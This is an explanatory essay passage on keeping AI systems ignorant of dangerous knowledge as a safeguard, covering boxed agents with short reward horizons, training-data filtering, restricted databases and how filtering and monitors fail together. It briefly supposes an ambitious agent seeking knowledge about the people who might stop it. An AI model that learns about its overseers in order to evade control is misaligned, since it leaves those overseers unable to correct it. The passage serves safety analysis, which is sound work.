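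Irrelevance is the only barrier to knowledge that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily weaken, because a better reasoner is better at recognizing which facts are useless to it. But this barrier fails if the robot's task changes or its designers reward curiosity. A camera that doesn't matter to a robot planning an hour of deliveries may also matter to one planning a month of them. For an agent with ambitious long-term goals, almost anything about the people who might stop it is relevant.

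Relying on dangerous knowledge being irrelevant to a system's goals is partly circular, because developers who could control those goals well enough would have less need to keep the system ignorant. But it may be easier to limit how far ahead a system's rewards extend than to give it good values, and BoMAI needs only such a limit and a sealed room. The limit would make the system less useful for long projects, so developers who want more capable agents will be under pressure to relax it.

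### Whether a temporary safeguard is worth having

Critics of safety through ignorance argue that it depends on a deficiency that developers are working to remove. Developers want models with better reasoning, longer memories and more tools, and each of these can supply withheld knowledge. The safeguard may also fail without warning, since a filtered model can pass every test and then fail after somebody connects it to a search engine. And if developers believe that a system's ignorance keeps it safe, they may put less effort into making it safe if it gains the knowledge.

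This is a strong case against relying on ignorance alone, but delay is still useful. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall every copy. A filter that makes misuse harder for a few years gives others time to prepare, and the added difficulty will make some people give up.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model can give developers more control over who uses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could give the model a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in its prompt would then be an advantage. Filtering training data can also make a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, although earlier studies had found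 that removing toxic text from training data could make it harder to teach a model to respond properly to toxic requests.

Keeping a system ignorant adds less to other safeguards when they tend to fail in the same cases. If filtering and a monitor each fail independently in 10% of cases, both fail in 1%. But if a single improvement in the system would defeat both in 8% of cases, both fail in at least 8%. So it is better to pair filtering with safeguards that would still work if the system knew everything, such as a physical limit on what it can do. For the robot, this could be a speed limiter that works whether or not the camera is on.
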